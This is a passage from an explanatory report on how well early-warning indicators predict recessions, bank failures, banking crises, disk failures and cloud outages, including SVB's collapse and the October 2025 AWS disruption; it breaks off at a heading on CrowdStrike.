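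The index's older record looks better than it should because its publishers have often changed it after the fact to improve its performance, as Estrella and Mishkin pointed out. For example, the Conference Board added the interest-rate spread in 1996, and in 2005 it announced a switch from the spread's monthly change to its level. A chart of today's index therefore shows readings for past recessions that nobody could have seen at the time.

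Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, tested the index using the data a forecaster would have had at each date, as first published rather than as later revised. According to McGuckin and Ozyildirim's summary, the index helped predict industrial production in tests on revised historical data, but not in real time. This is probably the best-known demonstration that revisions can make an indicator look more predictive than it was.

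Later evidence is more favorable to the index. *Real‐time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011) covers 1989 to 2009 and finds that the index helped predict industrial production growth one to six months ahead, using the data available at the time. The two results concern different decades and different versions of the index, so both may be right. Neither is much evidence about recessions in particular, since an indicator can improve forecasts of ordinary changes in factory output and still fail to predict the turning points.

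Data revisions can make a recession model look more accurate in hindsight than it was at the time. *Do Vibes Predict Recessions?* (Petrosky-Nadeau, Sung and Wilson, 2026), a San Francisco Fed paper, tested one forecasting model on both the data available at each date and today's revised data. The model's score was the area under a curve that plots precision against the detection rate, where higher is better. For recessions within twelve months, it scored 0.32 in real time and 0.54 with revised data. For recessions within six months, the gap was much smaller, at 0.48 against 0.50. The yield curve avoids this problem because nobody revises past interest rates.

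Another common problem is that an indicator can fit past recessions better than it predicts new ones. In 1989 the economists James Stock and Mark Watson published a carefully designed leading index. Applied to the recessions of 1973–75, 1980 and 1981–82, it was quite accurate one quarter ahead, and better than either the yield spread or stock prices, but it completely missed the next recession, which began in 1990. The older official index gave several false signals during the growth years of 1982 to 1990. The yield curve put the probability of the 1990 recession at 25% a year ahead, which was a weaker signal than before earlier recessions but still well above normal. Estrella and Mishkin suggest that the signal was weaker because tight monetary policy played a smaller part in that recession than in the earlier ones.

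Stock and Watson returned to the question in *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Perform During the 2001 Recession?* (2003). They found that the interest-rate spread and stock prices had given some warning of a slowdown, but building permits, consumer confidence and several other familiar indicators had given little or none. Even the useful indicators did not point to a drop as sharp as the one that came. Different indicators had worked in each recession, and there was no reliable way to know in advance which ones would.

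### Detecting a recession that has already begun

Some indicators that people call recession warnings only detect a recession that is already under way. They are still useful because official announcements are slow. Since 1979 the NBER committee has taken about seven months on average to announce that a recession has started, and about 15 to announce that one has ended. CFA Institute's *Recession Risk Through a Real-Economy Lens* (2026) puts the range at four to 21 months. An indicator that detects a recession two or three months after it starts can therefore be well ahead of the official announcement.

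The Sahm rule is the best-known recession detector. It takes the average unemployment rate over the last three months and subtracts the lowest three-month average of the past year. A rise of half a percentage point has historically coincided with the start of a recession. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed the rule in 2019 as a trigger for automatic payments to households. The rule gives no lead time, but Congress would have approved the payments in advance, so the government could respond faster.

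The rule gave a false alarm in the summer of 2024, which would have sent out the payments if Congress had adopted Sahm's automatic trigger. Unemployment averaged 4.13% from May to July, up from a low of 3.6% a year earlier, so the reading was 0.53 percentage points. Sahm doubted that a recession had begun. She argued that immigration had enlarged the workforce, which can raise unemployment even if employers are not cutting jobs.

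Pascal Michaillat tried to build a faster detector in *Early and Accurate Recession Detection Using Classifiers on the Anticipation-Precision Frontier* (2025). He combined unemployment with job vacancies, which tend to fall as a recession begins, and used a computer to generate millions of possible rules. He kept only those that identified all 15 American recessions between 1929 and 2021 without a false alarm. Among these, the rules that signaled recessions earliest were the least consistent in their timing. Michaillat uses "precision" to mean this consistency, not the share of alarms that are right. He chose rules from the more consistent end of the range, and together they detected recessions about two months after they started, on average.

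Michaillat's method makes the choice between speed and consistency explicit, while most designers make it without saying so. The rules' perfect record is less impressive because he selected them for it, and he ran placebo tests and backtests to address that concern. But the method's first big test after publication seems to have gone badly. Using data up to May 2025, it gave a probability of about 70% that the United States was already in recession. The NBER has not dated a recession to that period, and output has kept growing.

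None of the main indicators was signaling a recession in late 2026. The ten-year rate was 0.83 percentage points above the three-month rate in October, and the Cleveland Fed put the probability of a recession in a year's time at 10.6%. Estrella and Mishkin's thirty-year-old formula gives about 9% for the same spread. EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in November* (2026) reported a Sahm reading of zero, with unemployment at 4.1%. The Conference Board's Leading Economic Index had barely moved since July, falling 0.1% in August. But Econbrowser noted some weakness, with consumer spending flat over the latest two months.

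### How professional forecasters have done

Professional economic forecasters can use all these indicators and anything else they know. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examines their growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It counts a recession whenever a country's output fell over a calendar year, which happened 153 times. In April of the preceding year, the average private forecast showed a fall in output for only five of the 153, or about 3%.

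Forecasters cut their forecasts faster before and during recession years than in other years, but not nearly fast enough, and they underestimated the damage until the year was almost over. Official forecasts were practically identical to private ones, so governments had no better warning.

The test is somewhat harsh on forecasters. A forecaster who sees a 30% chance of recession will normally still forecast modest growth, because growth is more likely. The yield curve is counted as giving a warning at a probability of 25%, whereas a published growth forecast counts as a warning only when the forecaster thinks a recession is the most likely outcome. Asking forecasters for probabilities would be fairer. The slow revisions are still hard to excuse, since a forecaster who took full account of the new evidence would have changed the forecast much sooner. In practice, a published forecast of growth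 next year gives almost no reassurance about a recession.

### What newer methods gain

Most recent work tries to get more information from many indicators at once. The Philadelphia Fed's on/off method, developed by Minchul Shin and Rahul Billakanti, discards information about how weak each indicator is. They argue that before a rare event it matters whether an indicator has become unusually weak, not exactly where it stands within its normal range. An earlier study borrowed a similar idea from earthquake prediction.

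According to the Philadelphia Fed, the on/off version consistently beats standard forecasting models and matches or beats a far more complex machine-learning method. It does particularly well at the start of a recession. It also relies about as much on the labor market as on interest rates, while standard models depend mostly on interest rates. That could have been useful in 2022, when the yield curve was inverted but employment was strong.

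The CFA Institute's study similarly uses data on consumption, housing, jobs and production to correct financial signals. Adding these data raised the share of months the model classified correctly from 84% to 89% and reduced false alarms. The reduction in false alarms matters more than the gain in accuracy because recessions are rare.

Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues asked whether sentiment data contain warnings of recession that conventional statistics lack. Their sentiment model uses consumer surveys, the tone of economic news, a newspaper-based measure of policy uncertainty and the Federal Reserve's reports from local businesses. Their other model uses more than 130 conventional economic and financial series. Both models forecast from August 1999 onward, using only the data available at the time. The table shows their results for predicting a recession within the next six months, with the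 alarm threshold set at a probability of 25%.

| | Sentiment data | Conventional data |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (months) | 23 | 17 |
| Misses | 20 | 26 |
| False alarms | 64 | 17 |
| Correct silences | 209 | 256 |
| Precision | 26% | 50% |

The sentiment model detected more recessions and gave a clear signal before the mild recession of 2001, which the conventional model missed. It also gave almost four times as many false alarms. These came in early 2003, around the invasion of Iraq; in late 2011, during the European debt crisis; and in 2022, when Americans were pessimistic about prices but most had jobs.

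The 43 months counted as followed by a recession come from only three recessions, and 25 of those months fall after the official start of the recession. Much of what looks like anticipation in the table may therefore be detection of a recession already under way. Neither model gave any signal before the pandemic recession of 2020.

Combining sentiment with conventional data worked better at short range than using either alone. The combined model tended to discount gloomy sentiment when the conventional data looked healthy. In July 2022, the sentiment model put the probability of recession at 61%, and the combined model put it at 13%. In September 2007, three months before the economy peaked, the separate models gave 21% and 25%, while the combined model gave 88%. But the combined probability still reached 47% in April 2025, during worries about trade policy, and no recession followed.

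The apparent gain from adding sentiment depends on the measure. For recessions within six months, it raised the conventional model's AUC only from 0.850 to 0.855, but raised the precision-based score from 0.48 to 0.56. For recessions within twelve months, Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues found that the AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.73, and that the combined model did worse than the conventional model at the 25% alarm level. Sentiment seems to help most when a recession is close or has already started, which leaves little time for a policy that takes a year to work.

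## Bank failures and banking crises

Researchers can measure misses and false alarms much more reliably for bank failures than for American recessions, because thousands of banks have failed, nearly all after publishing accounts, while there have been only about a dozen postwar recessions. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2024) uses balance sheets for most American banks since the Civil War. The data cover national banks from 1863 to 1941 and all commercial banks from 1959 to 2024, about 37,000 banks, of which 5,120 failed. The tests on the older banks stop in 1934, when federal deposit insurance began. Before then, depositors had a strong reason to run at the first sign of trouble, so the older data show what failures look like without a government safety net.

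### How banks weaken before they fail

The forecasts are based on three features of a bank's accounts: how close it is to insolvency, how much it depends on expensive funding, and how fast it has grown.

A bank is insolvent when its assets are worth less than its debts. Correia and colleagues gauge how close modern banks are to insolvency by their net income as a share of assets. National banks before 1934 did not have to report their income, so for those banks Correia and colleagues use the share of the owners' capital that came from retained profits.

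Ordinary checking deposits are a bank's cheapest funding because customers accept little or no interest on them. A bank that can't attract enough of them has to rely on what economists call *noncore funding*, meaning fixed-term deposits at higher rates or loans from other institutions. Heavy use of noncore funding can be a symptom of losses, since a bank that is losing money has to borrow to cover them, but it also makes the losses worse by raising the bank's interest costs. Correia and colleagues don't try to distinguish symptom from cause, which isn't necessary for forecasting failures.

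Growth is the earliest warning sign and the easiest to mistake for success. On average, failing banks grew by 34% after inflation between ten and three years before failure, mostly by making more loans. They then shrank. Among modern banks, the share of troubled loans rose by 10 percentage points over the last five years before failure, and capital fell by 8% of assets. Noncore funding rose by 18% of assets over the final decade.

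Weak earnings and expensive funding signal a much higher risk of failure together than separately. A bank in the worst 5% on both measures had a 27% chance of failing within three years, in both the older period and the modern one. The average bank's chance was 2.5% in the older period and 1% in the modern one.

### How well the accounts predict failure

To test these measures, Correia and colleagues estimated each bank's chance of failing each year, using only data up to that year. The table gives the AUC of those forecasts.

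| Failure within | 1863–1934 | 1959–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.851 | 0.945 |
| Three years | 0.810 | 0.869 |
| Five years | 0.775 | 0.805 |

These scores are high for such simple models. They probably slightly overstate how well the models predict failure, because the economists fitted the models only to earlier data but chose their measures knowing what had caused banks to fail over the whole period.

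The accounts also predicted failure least accurately in the Great Depression, when most of the older banks failed. With models tailored to each period, the one-year AUC was 0.83 for 1863–1904, 0.90 for 1914–1928 and 0.73 for the Great Depression.

Correia and colleagues offer several reasons why modern failures are easier to predict. Accounting standards are better. Older banks usually had a single office, so a bad harvest or the collapse of one local employer could ruin a bank that had looked healthy. Lending booms before failure have also become larger. Finally, supervisors now decide when to close most failing banks. If they are slow to do so, the accounts have more time to deteriorate, which raises the AUC without improving anyone's foresight.

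AUC also doesn't show how many of the alarms are false. The next table shows the results of sounding an alarm whenever a bank's estimated chance of failing within a year exceeds a given level. The precision column follows from the other figures and the base rates of failure, which were 0.8% a year in the older period and 0.34% in the modern one.

| Period | Alarm level | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
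|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1863–1934 | 2% | 66% | 9.6% | about 5% |
| 1863–1934 | 5% | 39% | 2.8% | about 10% |
| 1863–1934 | 10% | 15% | 0.6% | about 17% |
| 1959–2024 | 2% | 89% | 5.5% | about 5% |
| 1959–2024 | 5% | 74% | 1.5% | about 14% |
| 1959–2024 | 10% | 51% | 0.4% | about 30% |

Catching nine in ten modern bank failures means accepting about 18 false alarms for every correct one. That ratio is reasonable if the response is an extra examination, but nobody could justify closing banks on such a signal.

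Some of these false alarms are only early. With the alarm level set so high that it caught just a tenth of failures, forecasts from earlier data gave alarms for the older banks that were followed by failure within a year 19% of the time, and within three years 30% of the time. For modern banks the share rose only from 47% to 51%, so about half of the banks that looked worst survived for at least three years.

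### What supervisors add

Supervisors see more than a bank's published accounts, because they can also read its loan files and question its managers. In *Supervising Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) used confidential records of more than 200,000 examinations between 2000 and 2023 to find out how much this access helps. About 550 of the roughly 10,000 banks in the data failed.

Ratings help a little at short range. In the last year before failure, banks had the worst rating, 5, in 70% of quarterly observations and a 4 in another 17%. Ratings of 1 or 2 made up only 7% of observations in that year but 52% over the last five years, so the ratings usually worsened late. The table compares the AUC of ratings with that of the accounts. Each row covers only failures in the years stated, so good forecasts of imminent failures cannot inflate the long-range scores.

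| When the bank fails | Ratings | Accounts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 0.960 | 0.936 | 0.957 |
| In the second or third year | 0.762 | 0.832 | 0.858 |
| In the fourth or fifth year | 0.656 | 0.778 | 0.790 |

Even loan growth alone (AUC 0.738) predicted failure four or five years ahead better than examiners did. The banks that had grown fastest were the most likely to fail within five years, yet examiners rated them only slightly worse than average. During the lending boom of 2000–2007, the share of banks rated 3 or worse stayed unusually low. In their 2026 slides on *Supervising Failing Banks*, Correia and colleagues call the ratings "reactive, rather than proactive".

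Examiners may have underestimated the danger of growth, as bank investors tend to, or they may have seen the danger and hesitated to act. An examiner who restrains a fast-growing bank that would have been fine visibly harms it, and has to defend the decision while the bank is reporting good profits.

The ratings' excellent one-year score also needs some discounting, because the agencies that assign the ratings help decide when a bank closes. A rating of 5 therefore partly predicts the supervisors' own next step, which raises the score. Supervisors also sometimes save a bank by making it raise capital, which lowers the score because the correct warning then counts as a false alarm. Nobody has measured either effect well.

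Supervisors also influence the accounts. Banks often correct their published figures just after an examination, and these corrections account for up to half of the fall in failing banks' capital over their last five years. The usual worry about revised data matters little here. When Correia and colleagues excluded the revisions, the one-year AUC of a model using earnings and funding fell only from 0.933 to 0.929. The more serious concern is that banks might report less honestly if nobody examined them, which would make the same model less accurate.

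The legal triggers for intervention mostly came too late to add anything. In their last year, only about a fifth of failing banks were in the bottom category of Prompt Corrective Action, and 17% still counted as well capitalized. By the last quarter, 58% were in the bottom category. Around a quarter of failing banks faced formal action under the rule before they closed. More than 80% faced some public enforcement action, compared with 35% of survivors, so supervisors had usually acted by then, but under their discretionary powers.

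### Whether runs bring down sound banks

This predictability is hard to reconcile with the theory that runs strike sound banks more or less at random, which goes back to Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig's 1983 model. If most failures happened that way, indicators based on banks' financial accounts could not do much better than guessing. Predictability is compatible with later models, such as Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner's, in which depositors run only on weak banks but can still destroy one that would have survived without the run. An AUC alone cannot show how often that happened.

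Before deposit insurance, bank failures that involved runs were almost as predictable as bank failures overall. Correia and colleagues treat a failure as involving a run if deposits fell by more than 7.5% between the bank's last published accounts and its closure. More than half of failures in that period met this definition. The AUC for predicting them was 0.839, compared with 0.851 for all failures.

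Another test uses what receivers recovered. If a bank was sound before a run, its loans should have been worth roughly their book value. On average, receivers before 1935 collected only 52% of the book value of a failed bank's assets, and they collected more than three quarters in only 8% of cases. The failure itself may have caused part of that loss, because a receiver may be worse at collecting loans than the banker who made them. Assuming no such damage, 81% of the failed banks were insolvent even without a run. If receivership destroyed a tenth of the assets' value and the bank was worth an extra 5% as a going concern, the share falls to 60%. The conclusion depends on these two numbers, which nobody can observe. The economists argue for fairly low values, because receivers often held assets for years to avoid selling them cheaply.

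But a study of failures cannot show whether runs endanger sound banks, because it leaves out the runs that banks survived. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used language models to search historical newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. More of these banks survived than failed. Among the weakest tenth of banks, 59% of those that suffered a run failed, while banks in the strongest tenth seldom failed after a run.

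The most direct test of Diamond and Dybvig's theory comes from 53 runs on national banks that newspapers attributed to confusion or false rumors, with no bad news about the bank or the economy. About 11% of these banks (roughly six) failed, and those that failed turned out to be weak or fraudulent. The sample is small, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that panic alone often destroys healthy banks.

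Some healthy banks survived runs because their owners put in more money or other banks lent to them. In 28% of the runs that did not end in failure, the bank stopped paying out cash for a while and later reopened. These measures took time, so the record of sound banks surviving runs they could slow down doesn't show that a sound bank today can survive any run.

Before deposit insurance, depositors lost an average of 34% in a failure, even though the accounts that would have warned them were public. Using more detailed models, Correia and colleagues calculate that, a year before they failed, almost half of failing banks had a greater than 20% chance of failing within three years. The accounts gave years of warning partly because so few people acted on them. If depositors had worked out the risk, they would have withdrawn their money earlier and the banks would have closed sooner, leaving the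 indicator with much less lead time.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) grew quickly by taking deposits from technology companies. According to the Federal Reserve, its assets rose from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so depositors had a reason to run. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value when rates rose. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that the bank ignored early signs of this risk and removed its hedges, the contracts that would have offset some of the losses.

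Outsiders could see much of this. At the end of 2022, the bank's parent company reported unrealized losses of about $15 billion on the bonds it meant to hold to maturity, against total equity of about $16 billion. Accounting rules kept those losses out of the headline capital figures, as they later did at Republic First, but an attentive reader could find them in the notes to the financial statements.

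The standard failure models would probably not have flagged SVB, though. Of the three features they use, only its growth looked alarming. It was still profitable, and its funding came mainly from ordinary deposits, which count as safe in those models. The models were fitted mostly to data on banks that made bad loans, while SVB's problem was a fall in the price of good bonds combined with depositors who could all leave at once.

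Its supervisors had more information. The table below lists what they did, based mostly on the Federal Reserve's account of its own supervision.

| Date | Supervisors' action |
|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | Rated management satisfactory and liquidity (the ability to pay out cash) strong |
| 2020–2022 | Noted weaknesses in handling interest-rate risk at three yearly examinations, without a formal finding |
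| February 2021 | Moved the bank into the program for large banks after it passed $100 billion in assets |
| November 2021 | Issued six formal findings on liquidity |
| May 2022 | Issued findings on the board, internal audit and risk management |
| August 2022 | Downgraded the bank's overall rating |
| November 2022 | Issued a formal finding on its interest-rate models |

The source for the August downgrade is ABA Banking Journal's report on the inspector general's review. Correia and colleagues say SVB was rated 2 before it failed, but that may be its rating from before the August downgrade. Supervisors never finished the later downgrade, which was specifically for interest-rate risk.

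On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it was selling bonds and wanted to raise capital. The next day depositors withdrew $40 billion, roughly a quarter of the bank's deposits. By comparison, deposits in the modern data fell by an average of 2.5% just before failure, and by more than a fifth in only 3% of cases. There was not enough time to arrange any of the measures that had rescued sound banks in the nineteenth century.

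Whether SVB's failure was anticipated again depends on which indicator counts as the alarm. There is no sign that the bank's overall rating ever reached 4 or 5, so an alarm based on that rating would have missed the failure. The liquidity findings of November 2021 came sixteen months before the bank failed, which should have been enough time to make it hold more cash or find more stable funding. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that supervisors underestimated how vulnerable the bank was and did too little about the problems they had identified.

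The second failing seems to have been the more important one, because supervisors used most of the lead time deciding whether to act. American Banker reported the inspector general's finding that examiners had identified significant issues in September 2021 but delayed a downgrade for almost a year to "gather sufficient evidence". Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. In 2018 the Federal Reserve had also raised the threshold for its large-bank program from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. When SVB reached that size, the Federal Reserve still had to assemble a new team, which then needed time to make its own assessment.

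SVB failed its own internal tests of whether it could meet heavy withdrawals, and it responded partly by changing the assumptions behind its risk measurements. That should have stood out to supervisors, even though the bank had 31 open findings at the end of 2022, many of them on matters such as computer access and data protection that had nothing to do with its collapse. The review does not report how many sound banks of a similar size had as many findings, so it is hard to tell how alarming the list as a whole should have looked at the time.

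### Predicting crises in whole banking systems

Bank supervisors want to know which banks are weak. Central banks and finance ministries also want to know whether many will fail together. To see whether forecasts for individual banks could predict this, Correia and colleagues averaged the banks' estimated chances of failure each year and compared the result with the share that failed the following year. The averages explained 40% of the variation in the failure rate over the whole period and 81% from 1970 to 2024, but they fell well short of the actual rate in the Great Depression.

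The 81% is less impressive than it looks, because the forecasts could use data from after the crisis was widely known. Supervisors now close banks slowly, so the failures that followed the 2008 crisis peaked in 2010, and a forecast for that year could use accounts from the end of 2009. Predicting the crisis in 2006 would have been harder.

To predict banking crises, economists mostly look at debt across the whole economy. The *credit-to-GDP gap* is the ratio of private borrowing to national output, minus that ratio's long-run trend. If borrowing is 160% of output and the trend is 148%, the gap is 12 percentage points. A large gap means that debt has grown much faster than the income available to repay it. The *debt service ratio* is the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments. Drehmann and Juselius, working at the Bank for International Settlements, found that these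 two indicators outperformed the others they tested. The gap was better several years before a crisis, and the debt service ratio was better just before one. This order makes sense because debts build up long before borrowers become unable to afford the payments.

Under the international Basel III agreement, regulators already use the gap as a guide to when banks should hold extra capital. The suggested amount rises from zero when the gap is 2 percentage points to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets when it is 10 points. Regulators may depart from the guide, and a gap can stay open for years without anything going wrong.

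*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. When borrowing and asset prices had both risen unusually fast over three years, in either the business or the household sector, a crisis began within the next three years about 40% of the time. When neither had risen fast, the figure was about 7%.

So roughly 60% of these alarms were false, meaning that no crisis followed within three years. At the crisis rate in Drehmann and Juselius's sample, a random alarm would be right 12–15% of the time, so the combination is about three times as good as chance. By the cost rule, a government should act on an alarm whenever the precaution costs less than 40% of the loss it would avert. Modest increases in bank capital could well cost less than that, but deliberately causing a recession to stop the boom probably would not.

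Country-level forecasts remain much less accurate than forecasts for single banks. Correia and colleagues put the typical AUC for predicting crises from credit and asset prices at 0.65 to 0.75, even when researchers test the models on the same data they used to build them.

The most discouraging evidence comes from the 2008 crisis. In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, Rose and Spiegel (2009) tested which of more than 60 proposed causes, all measured in 2006 or earlier, explained how badly 107 countries suffered, judging by each country's output, stock market, exchange rate and credit rating. Most of the commonly cited causes had no reliable connection to the damage. This should have been an easy test, since the researchers knew when the crisis had happened and could pick from explanations proposed afterwards. They concluded that early warning systems, which must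 also predict the date, deserve skepticism.

Rose and Spiegel's result and the more hopeful ones are partly about different events. Drehmann and Juselius left out crises that came purely from losses on foreign loans, whereas Rose and Spiegel counted any country that suffered, including those whose own banks had lent carefully but whose exports collapsed when their customers stopped buying. An indicator of domestic borrowing can't be expected to anticipate a collapse in exports. But a finance minister has to deal with crises that start abroad as well as at home, so Rose and Spiegel's test is more relevant to a minister.

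### Which banks will fail, and when

Leading indicators have been much better at identifying weak banks than at predicting when they will fail. Between 2000 and 2023, a bank with the worst supervisory rating had about a 30% chance of failing within three years, more than 80 times the chance for a bank with the best rating. If that risk is spread evenly, the chance of failure in any given month is about 1%. First City Bank of Florida kept the worst rating for more than eleven years.

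The final trigger often has little to do with the bank's accounts. Correia and colleagues found that the accounts alone predicted runs much less well than they predicted failures. Predictions improved when they added news from outside the bank, such as a fall in the stock market, a rise in local business failures or a run on another bank in the same city. Such news arrives at short notice, so it can help explain when a run happened but gives people little time to prepare.

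The date of a bank's failure also depends on its supervisors. Some state-chartered banks alternate between state examiners and federal ones, who tend to be stricter, so which kind a bank had at the start of the 2008 crisis was largely a matter of luck. Correia and colleagues used this to measure the effect of strictness. They found that stricter supervision made a bank 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, a large effect given that the average chance was 3.4%. According to their slides, among the 116 failures they could compare, banks under strict supervision were closed 432 days earlier, though the margin of error is wide. Those closures cost the deposit insurance fund less, but stricter supervision also reduced lending during the crisis. The date of failure for many modern banks is therefore partly a decision, often made by the people with the best information about the bank.

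## Software and cloud outages

Unlike a weak bank, which can stay open for years, an online service can go from normal to unusable in minutes. Useful lead times for software are therefore minutes or hours. Hardware wears out more slowly and sometimes gives weeks of warning.

Engineers who run online services mostly watch how long the service takes to respond (its *latency*), how many requests fail, how many arrive, and how close resources such as memory are to running out. Latency and errors measure harm that is already happening. When an alarm sounds because 2% of requests are failing, customers are already seeing errors, so the alarm detects an outage after it has begun, as the Sahm rule does with a recession. The alarm is still useful because engineers can often stop a small failure from growing. Resource measures can give warning before a failure. If a disk is 80% full and fills by one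 percentage point an hour, engineers have 20 hours to make room. But this works only for failures caused by a resource running out gradually.

### Predicting which disks will fail

Disk drives should be a good test of failure prediction, because large companies own so many and each drive counts the errors it finds, under a standard known as SMART. *Failure Trends in a Large Disk Drive Population* (Pinheiro, Weber and Barroso) compared these counts with repair records for more than 100,000 drives at Google over nine months in 2005 and 2006.

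Google's study counted a drive as failed when technicians replaced it. This definition is imperfect, since other studies had found nothing wrong with 20–30% of supposedly failed drives. But the technicians weren't using the error counts to decide which drives to replace, so the counts couldn't predict replacements simply by causing them. A bank's rating, by contrast, partly predicts what its supervisors will do next.

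Four of the counts were closely related to failure.

| Error count | Drives with at least one | Chance of failing within 60 days of the first, relative to drives with none |
|---|---|---|
| Scan errors (faults found in background checks) | under 2% | 39 times |
| Reallocations (damaged areas swapped for spares) | about 9% | over 14 times |
| Offline reallocations (swaps made after background checks) | about 4% | over 21 times |
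| Probational counts (areas under suspicion) | about 2% | 16 times |

Despite these ratios, replacing every drive at its first error would mean discarding mostly working drives. Few drives fail in any 60 days, so most survive that period even at 39 times the usual risk. A little over 70% of drives survived for eight months after their first scan error, and about 85% did after their first reallocation. If a first scan error were treated as a prediction of failure within eight months, about seven in ten alarms would be false.

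The misses are a bigger problem. Over 56% of the drives that failed had no errors on any of the four counts, so a model using only those counts could detect at most 44% of failures. Over 36% had no errors on any SMART measure except temperature. Even that figure understates the misses, because the extra measures include seek errors, which appear on more than 72% of all drives and so barely separate bad drives from good ones.

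Earlier studies of a few thousand drives had detected up to 30% of failures with a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%. Even that low rate meant 20 to 43 false alarms for every 100 drives that failed, so at best between 41% and 60% of the alarms were right.

Pinheiro and colleagues also found little support for heat or heavy use, two popular warning signs. Hotter drives failed more often only at the top of the temperature range and among older drives, and cooler drives generally failed more often than drives at moderate temperatures. A temperature alarm, which engineers were usually advised to set, would therefore have been a poor predictor of failure.

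"Failure Trends in a Large Disk Drive Population" concluded that SMART data can help a company estimate how many drives it will lose, and so how many spares to buy, but not predict which ones will fail. It suggested that adding other signals, such as unusual slowness, might improve the predictions. The study covered consumer drives with spinning disks, so the exact figures may not apply to newer hardware. Companies can tolerate many unpredicted failures because they keep copies of their data on several drives.

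### Overload that outlasts its cause

Spare copies protect a service from broken parts, but a service can also fail when every part works. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Charapko and colleagues, 2021) describes one way this happens, drawing on a decade of running very large systems. In a *metastable failure*, a trigger pushes a busy system into a bad state, and the system stays there after the trigger is gone.

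Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. When an app gets no answer in time, it retries up to twice.

1. A network fault blocks all answers for a minute.
2. Every app now makes three attempts, so the load rises from 700 requests a second to 2,100.
3. The network recovers, but the service can handle fewer than half of the requests, and a queue forms. By the time the service reaches a request, the app has given up on it and sent another.
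4. Almost every request still fails, so the apps keep retrying and the load stays at 2,100.

The service is now using all its capacity on answers that nobody is waiting for. To restore it, engineers have to block enough customer requests that fewer than about 333 new ones a second get through. Even if each is tried three times, the load then stays within 1,000 requests a second, so the service can catch up and the retries stop.

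This gives two cut-offs, like those in the model of a bank run. The service recovers by itself below 333 new requests a second and fails above 1,000 whatever the apps do. Between those levels, it can be either healthy or stuck with the same number of customers, and latency and errors look normal until the trigger arrives. An indicator could show that the service is in this vulnerable range, but the service would have to leave two thirds of its capacity idle to stay out of it, so most efficient services are in that range most of the time.

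Bronson and colleagues argue that the root cause is often a feature that engineers added to make the system more efficient or reliable, as retries are here. Brooker (2021) called the paper important but thought it overstated how new the idea was, because specialists in control systems, health care and operations research already knew the problem well. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures in depth. They attributed at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, to this mechanism.

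Some researchers are trying to predict which systems are at risk. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) sketches a simple model that predicts whether a system has a state it can get stuck in. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro et al., 2025) combines mathematical models with simulations to find the conditions in which a service becomes vulnerable, and demonstrates the method on a simple example. Both approaches assess how vulnerable a system is, which could help an engineer decide how much spare capacity to keep or how often apps should retry, but neither would predict when an outage will happen.

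### The AWS failure of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault in one AWS database service led to more than fourteen hours of disruption for customers of the company's Northern Virginia data centers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives a detailed timeline.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | The database's internet address disappears and nobody can make new connections |
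| 12:38 am | Engineers identify the cause |
| 2:25 am | Engineers restore the address, but the system that manages AWS's servers becomes overloaded |
| 4:14 am | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting that system |
| 5:28 am | The system is managing all its servers again |
| 5:30 am | Some customers start to see errors from the service that distributes their traffic |
| 6:52 am | Monitoring detects the traffic problem |
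| 9:36 am | Engineers turn off an automatic safeguard that is making it worse |
| 2:20 pm | The disruption ends |

The address disappeared because two copies of the program that installs new address lists interfered with each other. One copy checked that its list was the newest and started installing it, but was unusually slow. Meanwhile, the second copy installed a newer list and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then overwrote the newer list with its old one, and the second copy deleted that old list. This left the database with no address, and the automatic system couldn't repair it.

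The only sign of trouble AWS describes is that the first copy was running slowly "right before" the failure. An alarm on that delay would have given people minutes at most, too little time to work out what it meant. It would probably also have produced many false alarms, since a delay was harmless unless the second copy did its cleaning at exactly the wrong moment. Repeating the check just before each installation would have been more useful.

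The next stage was easier to anticipate. AWS's management system needs the database to check in with every physical server every few minutes. While the database was unreachable, more and more servers lost contact. When it came back, the system had so many servers to reconnect that attempts expired before they finished and went back in the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It closely resembles a metastable failure, because the overload continued after the database recovered.

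The number of servers waiting to reconnect had been growing for more than two and a half hours. An engineer who watched that number and knew how many reconnections the system could handle might have limited the work before the database came back online. But AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this state, so even a good alarm might not have led to quick action. The company has since said it will test this kind of recovery and limit incoming work based on the queue's length.

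In the last stage, AWS's own alarms caused damage. An automatic system tests the servers that distribute customers' traffic and removes any that fail. New servers were entering service before their network connections were ready, so healthy equipment kept failing the test, leaving service and returning when it next passed. The extra work slowed the tests, which triggered an automatic response that removed still more capacity. The people monitoring the system noticed the problem 82 minutes after customers began to see errors, and the errors eased only after engineers turned off the automatic response. A tripwire that acts without human approval shortens response time, but here it also turned false alarms into errors for customers.

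### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

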